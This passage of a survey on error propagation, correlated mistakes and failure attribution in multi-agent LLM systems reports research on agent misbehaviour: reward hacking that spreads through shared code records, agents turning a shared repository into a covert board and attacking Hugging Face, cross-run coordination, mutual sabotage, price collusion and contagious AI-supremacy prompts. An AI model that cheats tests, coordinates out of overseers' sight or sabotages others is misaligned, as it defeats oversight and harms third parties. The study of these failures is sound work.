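In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), errors appear to fade without any checks. The study used 500 chains of two or three agents writing about ten familiar topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. A score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. These agents had more information than Singh and Pawar's. Each one saw the original prompt and all earlier outputs, and the models know a lot about photosynthesis from training, but not about a particular company's costs.

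Part of the fall comes from the order of the models. The average score for GPT-5.3 matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and the average for Llama 3 70B matches that for third agents just as closely. GPT-5.3 must therefore always have gone first in the main experiment and Llama always third, so the fall mixes the effect of revision with a change of model. In a separate test that varied the order, chains ended at 0.263 and 0.271 with Llama last, and at 0.326 and 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scores 0.418 when it goes first, so revision seems to help, but by less than the headline figures.

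The score also depends on how Jamshidi and colleagues calculate it. Leaving out the step that splits each text into separate claims raises the final score from 0.272 to 0.338, a change nearly as large as the average improvement at a handoff.

Of the individual claims tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed wrong, 7.3% got worse and 11.4% disappeared. These percentages mix claims that started out wrong with some that started out right, so 35.2% isn't the recovery probability r. They also leave out how many right claims stayed right, so e can't be calculated from them.

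Deleting a doubtful claim improves the score for unsupported claims without making the text more informative, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model with access to retrieved documents scored worse than the chains on unsupported claims, at 0.352, but was more accurate, at 0.815.

### Faults inserted on purpose

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare or too dependent on timing for researchers to wait for them. Fault injection, an old software-testing method, causes them deliberately.

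Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or used a language model to corrupt a fifth of the lines in its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% on average in linear systems, by 10.5% in flat ones, where all the agents talk to one another, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent sees several versions of the work. Structure may not explain the whole difference, because they tested one linear system and one flat system only on programming, the task that errors hurt most.

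A linear pipeline can recover from errors. In one linear system, an analyst, a coder and a tester solved 76.2% of a set of programming problems, but only 43.3% when the coder had faulty instructions. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to question what it received, and added an inspector to review and correct all messages. These changes raised the success rate to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. All the agents ran on the same model as before, so the model could evidently detect most of the errors when instructed to look for them.

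How often agents recovered also depended on the error, so no single value of r can describe such an agent. Agents dealt better with broken syntax than with code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three systems, performance rose when the share of corrupted lines in a message went from 40% to 60%, because the damage became obvious and other agents asked for corrections. In one conversation, an agent noticed an inserted error and had the code revised, which also fixed a mistake that was already there. In another, faulty code was approved because of a comment that the bug had been corrected.

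In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) inserted 15 types of fault into three systems. Designs with feedback loops neutralized more than 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. One fault, which they call blind trust, instructs an agent to accept everything from another agent as true, which comes close to setting r to zero. Stronger models weren't always more robust, partly because they followed corrupted instructions more strictly.

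One of their illustrations shows that an agent needs to check the user's original request to recover from an error. A user asks for a silk scarf, but the inserted fault changes the order to wool socks, and the shop replies that it can't find any. An agent that works only from this reply guesses that the user might accept a wool scarf and orders one, while an agent that goes back to the request finds the mistake and orders the silk scarf.

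The benefit of a loop is easy to calculate in a simple case. An agent is right with probability p. A reviewer sends back wrong work with probability d and never rejects right work, and each new attempt is independent of the last. The eventual success rate f then satisfies

f = p + (1 − p) × d × f

which gives f = p / (1 − (1 − p) × d). With p = 0.90 and d = 0.80, the loop raises the success rate from 0.90 to 0.978. If the agent repeats the same mistake on every attempt, though, the reviewer eventually misses it, and the success rate stays at 0.90.

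### Mistakes that stay in the context

The calculations so far treat the error rate as fixed. Sinha and colleagues found that an agent's earlier errors can raise it. Their task needs no planning. The model receives a list of words with a number for each, and in each turn it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they compared, answering without intermediate reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

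Accuracy on individual turns fell as well. A turn counts as right if the model adds the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying over a wrong total can't explain the fall. Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, an effect of length alone. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

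Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 after a clean history, but did worse after a history with mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this drop self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will also continue a pattern of errors.

Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of an error-free run, because it starts only after the first error. It makes further errors more likely in runs that already contain one. In a pipeline where later agents can repair one error but not five, this could make an otherwise recoverable run fail.

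Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. For a model without such reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced self-conditioning. This is another reason to start agents with a fresh context, besides keeping it short, but it works only if the next step doesn't depend on the turns left out. Telling models to check their earlier answers helped some of them in early turns but used up their context sooner, and others made new mistakes while checking.

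Most leading models now reason before they answer, so self-conditioning is probably weaker in current agents than in the models where Sinha and colleagues found it. Reasoning also greatly increases the number of steps a model can complete. In 2025, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, which by the product rule corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. Beyond their arithmetic task, Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In all these cases the mistakes were the agent's own, so it remains open whether mistakes in another agent's messages have the same effect.

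### Where very long chains end up

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for up to 500 rounds. Each call receives only the instruction and the latest sentence, so the sentences form a Markov chain. They also had models translate sentences into another language and back, and each round trip composes two kernels.

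If the model always chooses the most probable next token, the chain soon settles on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, chains keep changing for much longer. GPT-4o mini produced 24 to 31 distinct sentences on average in 50 rounds, depending on the source of the first sentence, and 104 to 163 in 500 rounds. Between 66% and 76% of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds, while 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer. A one-word change counts as a new sentence, so these figures measure how the wording varies and don't establish whether the meaning has drifted.

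The theory allows both outcomes. Geng and colleagues prove that relative entropy, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, can never increase when both pass through the same kernel. Two chains with different starting sentences therefore can't become easier to tell apart, but they may never merge. To merge, every sentence must eventually lead into the same group of sentences, which doesn't happen when two sentences on different subjects each settle into their own wording. The chain must also not be locked into a regular cycle, such as the alternation between "begin" and "start".

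Geng and colleagues also estimated transition probabilities from the first half of each 500-round chain, treating all rarely visited sentences as one state. The long-run distribution they implied predicted the second half slightly less well than the first half's plain frequencies did. The chains had evidently not settled after 500 rounds.

Other researchers have studied how content changes in experiments modeled on the telephone game. Perez and colleagues (2025) tracked properties such as the toxicity, difficulty and length of texts that passed from model to model. These properties drifted towards certain typical values, which the researchers call attractors, and the pull was stronger when the instructions were more open-ended. As Geng and colleagues note, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found that repeated generation distorts information even when the prompt asks the model to preserve the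 meaning.

Two cognitive scientists, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, published a theorem in 2007 about where such drift leads in an ideal case. They were studying how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In their model, all learners start with the same prior, which is how probable they consider each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each learner updates the prior by Bayes' rule using data from the previous learner, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the distribution of hypotheses along the chain approaches the prior, whatever the first learner believed.

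The main step is short. Suppose a learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The data it produces then have the distribution P(d) = Σ_h P(h) × P(d | h), and the next learner's hypothesis h′ has the distribution

Σ_d P(d) × P(h′ | d) = P(h′)

because updated beliefs, averaged over all the data that might have come, equal the prior. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It does reach it, as long as every hypothesis has some chance of leading to every other.

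In a variation of the machine part example, all the agents assume in advance that 20% of parts are faulty. Each agent passes on a one-word verdict that matches its own conclusion 90% of the time. The first agent has examined the part and is certain that it is faulty. The probability that an agent concludes "faulty" is 0.63 after one handoff, 0.23 after five and 0.20 after ten, when the examination no longer has a noticeable effect. If verdicts match 99% of the time, the probability falls more slowly, reaching 0.63 only after ten handoffs, but it still approaches 0.20.

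Language models are not exact Bayesian learners, and the theorem doesn't hold for learners that always choose the most probable hypothesis. The theorem is still a useful guide to the direction of drift. In a long relay, the answer will tend towards what the models would say without any evidence.

The same proof also gives a remedy, which is to send every agent the original evidence E along with the latest message. P(h | E) then replaces P(h) throughout the proof, and the chain settles on the beliefs that the evidence supports. However, every agent has to read E again, and so loses some of the benefit of a short context.

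## Whether agents influence each other only through messages

Giving every agent the same evidence also means that one misleading passage can cause errors in all of them. The chain model leaves this out because it assumes that, given the message an agent received, its errors are independent of earlier agents' errors. This assumption can also fail when agents share a base model or were trained on similar data, when they work in the same environment, such as a set of files or a code repository, or when they communicate through a channel the designer did not intend.

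Two calls to an LLM use separate random draws, so on one fixed task, two agents' errors are independent given what each agent reads, even if the same model runs both. Their errors become dependent when we average over many tasks, as we must to measure an error rate, because a task that is hard for the model in one call is usually hard for it in the next. A shared file can link two agents even on a single task, because one agent can read what the other wrote there even if no message contains it.

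### Two checkers that fail together

Suppose two agents check the same work, and each misses an error with probability e. Let k be the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. By definition,

k = (P(both fail) − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = e² + k × e × (1 − e)

With e = 0.1 and k = 0.5, both checkers fail with probability 0.055, compared with 0.01 if they failed independently. The second checker misses 55% of the errors that the first one missed, so adding it cuts missed errors by 45% rather than the 90% a designer would expect.

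Anchan and Sen get the same formula from a model in which, with probability k, all the checkers share a single random draw, and otherwise each makes its own. In this model, adding checkers cannot bring the error rate of a majority vote below k × e, which is 0.05 here. Similar reasoning applies to an agent that verifies another's work. If half of the errors have a cause that also misleads the verifier, a verifier that would otherwise catch 90% of the errors catches only 45%.

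The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often larger groups fail. The checkers in the last column of the table also have an error rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5. On nine of every eleven tasks they never fail, and on the other two each fails 55% of the time, independently of the others.

| How often all of them fail | Independent | One shared draw half the time | Two hard tasks in eleven |
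|---|---|---|---|
| 2 checkers | 1% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 checkers | 0.1% | 5.05% | 3.0% |
| 9 checkers | Almost never | 5.0% | 0.08% |

A majority vote reverses the order of the last two columns. Each checker fails on the hard tasks more than half the time, so a vote among very many checkers gets nearly all of those tasks wrong. The resulting error rate is 18% of all tasks, which is worse than a single checker's and much worse than the 5% for checkers with a shared draw. Anchan and Sen's general upper bound for this error rate and correlation is 22%. To find out how a panel will do, a tester therefore has to run the whole panel on the same tasks.

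### How often models make the same mistakes

Measured correlations are well above zero, even between models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

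The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences. Independent errors would have produced less than one such case, while the shared-draw model would predict about 127. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × k)

For nine models this gives 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/k, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

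Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. To allow for this, Kohli simulated independent models with the same error rates at each level of human disagreement. Human disagreement explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer levels. But people and models may find different sentences hard. About half of the confusions shared by all nine models came from choosing "contradiction" too readily, a bias that human disagreement would not reveal.

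*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options look right to almost anyone. More worryingly, pairs of accurate models agreed on errors more often than pairs of weaker ones, even after allowing for company, size and architecture. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted any mistake that it would also have made. Better models make fewer errors, but they may also be less likely to catch the errors other good models make.

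*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations in forecasting, from 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By Kohli's formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from research published in 2014, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise the rest.

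Agents that share a model can also make the same choice when they have many options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all run on Claude.

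### What agents share besides a model

Similar choices do more damage when agents draw on the same resource. Anthropic asked a group of agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. The agents sent each other no messages, but each one's chance of success depended on the requests the others made.

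Agents can also influence each other through prices. In a market game, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A diagram with arrows only for messages would show these agents as independent sellers.

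In a third experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling any of them about the others. The agents noticed changes they hadn't made, assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

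### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

These experiments show that agents can affect one another without messages, but they don't measure the size of the effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures it in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

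When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. Software marked each submission in the record as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

That comparison could exaggerate the influence, because the cheats came from live teammates using the same model on the same problem, and a problem that tempts one agent will tempt the others. Vaid therefore also ran experiments with prepared records that differed only in the number of accepted cheats they showed. Showing one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Luna's 44% is probably so high because the agents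 also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even rejected cheats had some effect on Luna, perhaps because they still showed how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated.

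Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, no agents besides the planted ones cheated in 3,055 submissions. The spread of cheating evidently depends on the task as well as the neighbors, and all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

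A pair of experiments compared agents that continued in the same conversation with fresh agents that received only the previous agent's notes. In both, the second problem started with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen no cheat. Among fresh agents, 39% cheated if the previous agent had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if it had not. The notes passed on little of the bad influence, so losing information at a handoff can protect the next agent.

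### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the attack. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each from the others. If the isolation had worked, each agent's run would have been a separate factor in the joint distribution.

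Some agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, they noticed traces of one another in a shared software repository and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the evaluation was scored than to steal answers.

The board clearly affected what the agents did. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to inform the group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached some results that single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

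It is less certain how much the board changed the agents' inclinations. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who did may have been easy to persuade. The 90% is therefore not comparable to Vaid's results with prepared records. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to others. That training would be a shared cause, present before any agent sent a message. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for these evaluations, so the incident is weak evidence of how far such a group would get under ordinary supervision.

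The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, but the company could redact non-public information. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They did not examine earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

Anderson describes a smaller case from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. Testers normally count separate runs as independent samples, but a channel between runs makes the measured error rate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent runs.

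### Evidence that influence is weak

By one measure, there appears to be almost no coupling between agents that exchange only text. In *The Contagion Tensor*, Liu (2026) sorts each agent's answers into categories and measures how far their distribution is from even. Liu then divides the average for connected agents by the average for isolated ones, so a ratio of 1 means that communication made no difference on this measure. For agents with identical instructions, the ratios were 0.998 and 1.025 with DeepSeek-Chat and 1.017 with GPT-4o mini.

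These results are weak evidence of independence. Communication in Liu's tests consisted of software moving each agent's distribution 30% of the way towards the group average at every third step. Agents with identical instructions are already close to that average, so the adjustment changes very little. With five different personas, the ratio fell to 0.88. Averaging would also explain this, because a mixture of different distributions is more even than the originals. The ratio rose to 1.72 for agents that saw images, but the isolated agents in the baseline had read text, so the images themselves may have caused the rise.

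The ratio can also miss influence completely. Suppose one agent answers yes 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second then starts to copy the first. The second now also answers yes 80% of the time, which is as far from even as 20%, so the ratio stays at 1.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tested influence more directly by telling agents a neighbor's opinion as a number from 0 to 100 and varying that number. For each point of change, Claude Opus 4.8's answer moved by 0.15 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 0.43, with three other models in between. An unattributed number had nearly the same effect as a neighbor's opinion. The results show that agents exchanging only text do affect one another. The chain model allows for this influence because it travels in the message.

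Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Mind Viruses* that harmful influence is limited. They gave one of six coding agents an idea and the urge to spread it, using prompts that another LLM had refined over several generations to make them more contagious. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Few agents adopted an idea that had to reach them through an intermediary, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

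They also ran chains of up to ten handoffs in which software cleared each agent's context between meetings, so an idea could persist only in files. Many ideas kept spreading but lost their original content. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems became a general request that agents treat one another's minds as real. Prompts that instructed agents to copy the text word for word kept more of their original content.

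The contrast with Vaid's results probably comes from what the agents stood to gain. A cheat solves the problem a coding agent is stuck on, while whales don't help it write code. The message board offered the same kind of help to OpenAI's agents with impossible tasks. Warnings also worked less well in Vaid's experiments when the record marked a cheat as accepted. Even after a teammate warned about the faulty test, 82% of agents copied such a cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabeled one.

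### Adding the missing variable

The chain model can accommodate a shared cause if we give it a variable of its own. Let z be the kind of task, such as hard or easy for the base model. Then

P(a, b, c | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × A(a | x, z) × B(b | a, z) × C(c | b, z)

Once z is fixed, the agents form an ordinary chain again. In the example where two in eleven tasks are hard, the checkers' failures have a correlation of 0.5 over all tasks but are independent within the hard tasks and within the easy ones.

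If there are three kinds of task, a strict chain of ten agents needs 19 measured probabilities for each kind, plus two numbers for how common the kinds are, for a total of 59. That is manageable if the tester can tell which kind a task belongs to. Otherwise, the tester has to infer the kinds from the pattern of failures. This requires running every agent on the same tasks, several times per task, to tell whether failures are due to a hard task or to chance.

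The state should include any files the agents share, as well as the message. Suppose agent A leaves a configuration file broken in 10% of runs and agent B never mentions it. Agent C succeeds 95% of the time when the file works and 30% when it is broken. A tester who looks only at messages finds that C succeeds 88.5% of the time and may try to improve C or B's messages, even though repairing the file would raise the rate to 95%. The number of combinations to consider grows quickly with the number of files. Ten files, each either working or broken, have 1,024 combinations, though a tester can usually rule out most of them by checking logs of which agent opened which file.

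An experiment can reveal unintended channels that nobody could list in advance. The tester keeps the task and B's message to C fixed, changes what A did and runs C again. If C's results change more than chance would explain, something from A is reaching C by another route. If they don't, but A and C still tend to fail on the same tasks when B's messages look alike, a shared cause is the more likely explanation.

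Testing each pair works for a few agents, but a group of 1,200 has 719,400 pairs, and testing them all might not be enough. In Yang's experiments, influence had to be measured in the kind of group where it would operate. DeepSeek's model moved furthest towards a single neighbor but held its position in group discussions, while Claude and GPT-5.5 moved least towards one neighbor but converged in groups.

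In a large group, it is usually easier to close a channel than to model it, for example by replacing a shared record with short notes. But closing a channel can also remove useful influence. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Independent agents found only 12 of the same flaws, although within the same directories the two methods found about as many flaws per token.

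## Which agent and step caused a failure

Hidden channels make a failed run hard to trace, because an agent may have acted on something that no message mentions. Even in a strict chain whose probabilities we know exactly, reasonable measures of responsibility can point to different agents.

### Sharing out the failures of A, B and C

In the example with agents A, B and C, the final answer is wrong in 15.625% of runs. One way to assign responsibility is to blame whichever agent made the first error. Four of the eight paths end in failure:

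| Path | Probability | First error |
|---|---|---|
| A right, B right, C wrong | 0.04275 | C |
| A right, B wrong, C wrong | 0.04050 | B |
| A wrong, B right, C wrong | 0.00100 | A |
| A wrong, B wrong, C wrong | 0.07200 | A |

A made the first error in 0.07300 / 0.15625 = 47% of failures, B in 26% and C in 27%.

Another way is to calculate how far the pipeline's failure rate would fall if one agent were always right, whatever it read. With A always right, the failure rate falls by 6.375 percentage points, to 9.25%. With B always right it falls by 10.625 points, and with C always right it falls by 15.625 points, to zero. These reductions add up to more than twice the original failure rate because correcting different agents can prevent the same failures. Once C is always right, for example, correcting A or B prevents no further failures.

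The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, handles this overlap by averaging each repair's effect over every order in which the repairs could be made. The table shows how many points each repair removes at its place in the order.

| Order of repairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6.375 | 4.25 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 6.375 | 0 | 9.25 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10.625 | 5 |
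| B, C, A | 0 | 10.625 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 15.625 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 15.625 |
| Average | 2.125 | 4.25 | 9.25 |

Dividing the averages by 15.625 gives A 14% of the responsibility, B 27% and C 59%.

C's share is so large because C writes the final answer, and the calculation assumes that a repaired C could get it right even from a wrong message. If a repaired agent instead makes no new errors but recovers from other agents' errors only as often as before, the same averaging gives A 43%, B 27% and C 30%, close to the first-error shares. A Shapley share therefore means little without a description of the assumed repair.

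### Decisive errors and inevitable failures

A developer with one failed run in front of them wants to find a particular step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the target that most later work uses. For each mistaken step t in a failed run, let

D(t) = 1 if the run would have succeeded with step t corrected, and 0 otherwise

Any step with D(t) = 1 is a decisive error. The earliest such step counts as the cause of the failure, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible. *DCFA* (2026), which describes another attribution method, argues that this step is the most useful place to make a repair.

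The definition depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in every run that was still recoverable, because everything after it becomes correct too. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead let the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. Suppose agent A makes a mistake, B corrects it and C then makes a mistake of its own. A's mistake is decisive under the literal reading, but C's is decisive under the second reading if C would have made the same mistake even if A had been right.

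Some failures have no decisive error. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) includes test cases in which two agents work in parallel and both need correcting before the run succeeds. In other cases either of two corrections would be enough, and choosing the earlier one is arbitrary. The paper's method reruns the workflow to find all the smallest sets of repairs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm, and concludes that responsibility then belongs to the agents as a group. The four forecasters whose probabilities added up to 2.50 are an example of this.

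The benchmark in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, published in April, uses a different target:

t* = the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure

Blaming the step that makes failure inevitable works poorly when agents are random, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. After A and B have both made errors, C still has a 10% chance of answering correctly. Strictly speaking, failure is never inevitable until C has answered, so C gets the blame every time.

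One remedy is to choose a threshold and blame the step at which the chance of success falls below it and stays there, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. The pipeline succeeds 27% of the time after a wrong message from A and 10% of the time after a wrong message from B. When both are wrong, the blame therefore falls on A with a threshold of 50% and on B with a threshold of 20%. The table lists the shares of blame under each measure.

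| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Shapley value, repaired agents always right | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| Shapley value, repaired agents make no new errors | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| Chance of success falls below 50% for good | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Chance of success falls below 20% for good | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| Failure strictly inevitable | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In practice, Chen and colleagues also consider the agents' roles. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent whose job is to check facts misses it, they blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until then. This is a sensible rule for assigning work, but it means two benchmarks can label the same log differently. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for another step, the origin, where the run first went off course in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come well before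 the decisive error.

Inevitability works better for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a record that no tool can restore. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such actions in 596 failed runs of one customer-service agent. After each change to the database, software checked whether the correct actions could still reach the required result. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained a step that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. The same agent took such an irreversible step in 36% of failed airline runs and 2% of failed retail runs, so the frequency of these steps depends largely on the task.

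### What a rerun can show

Suppose a run failed after all three agents made errors, and a developer wants to know whether A's error was to blame. The developer can replace A's message with a correct one and rerun B and C. The kernels determine how often the new run succeeds, here about 91% of the time. Such a claim is interventional because it describes what happens when someone changes a step and reruns the rest.

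The developer may instead be asking whether *this* run would have succeeded if A had been right and everything else, including the randomness behind each draw, had stayed the same. The kernels alone can't answer that counterfactual question. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a model's transition probabilities give the distribution of the next state after a different action, but not which state would have occurred on that occasion.

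A case with two outcomes shows why. An agent approves or rejects a report with equal probability, whichever of two messages it reads. In the failed run it read the first message and approved. The chance that it would have rejected the report after reading the second message depends on how its randomness works:

| Source of the randomness | Chance of a rejection |
|---|---|
| One coin toss, with the same meaning for both messages | 0 |
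| A separate coin toss for each message | 0.5 |
| One coin toss, with the opposite meaning for the second message | 1 |

The kernel is the same in all three cases, so a tester can't tell which case is true, no matter how many times they run the agent.

The ambiguity is smaller when an agent's output depends strongly on what it reads. Suppose B is wrong 80% of the time after a wrong message but only 5% of the time after a right one. Of the runs in which B was wrong after a wrong message, B would have been wrong either way in at most 0.05 / 0.80 = 6.25%, so the chance that a right message would have made B right is between 0.9375 and 1. If the agents' random draws are independent and their labels contain everything that matters, similar reasoning for C gives a chance of between 0.885 and 1 that correcting A would have made the whole run succeed.

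We need a structural causal model to get a single answer. It treats each random choice as a fixed function of the agent's input and a hidden random number. We keep the hidden numbers consistent with the actual run, change one action and recalculate what follows. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic use the Gumbel-Max model in their experiments, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the option with the highest total. With two options, this gives the first row of the table, and 0.9375 for B. The model rules out some strange counterfactuals, but choosing it is an assumption that data from the agents can't confirm.

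A developer can record the random numbers the sampling software used and replay them after changing a message. The answer then depends on that software as well as the model's probabilities. The changed message may also alter the length of the next text, so that the recorded numbers no longer line up with the same choices.

Reruns are still useful evidence if they have a control. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators corrected the step they had labeled and resumed the run from there. The paper concludes only that such a step lies on a causal path to the failure, not that it is the unique cause. Even that conclusion needs more caution if runs often succeed on a second try without any correction. When A and B were right and only C made an error, running C again without a correction succeeds 95% of the time. It is therefore better to compare corrected and uncorrected reruns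 from the same point. After a wrong message from A, correction raises the success rate from 27% to 91%, which is strong evidence that A's message matters.

### Causal accounts of responsibility

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic developed their account for decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes, in which several agents act together but each sees only part of the situation. This model suits an LLM pipeline because each agent can act only on what is in its context. Once a structural causal model has fixed the counterfactuals, a "but-for" test can determine whether the outcome would have been different without a given action. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed more elaborate tests that allow the but-for test to be applied under other circumstances.

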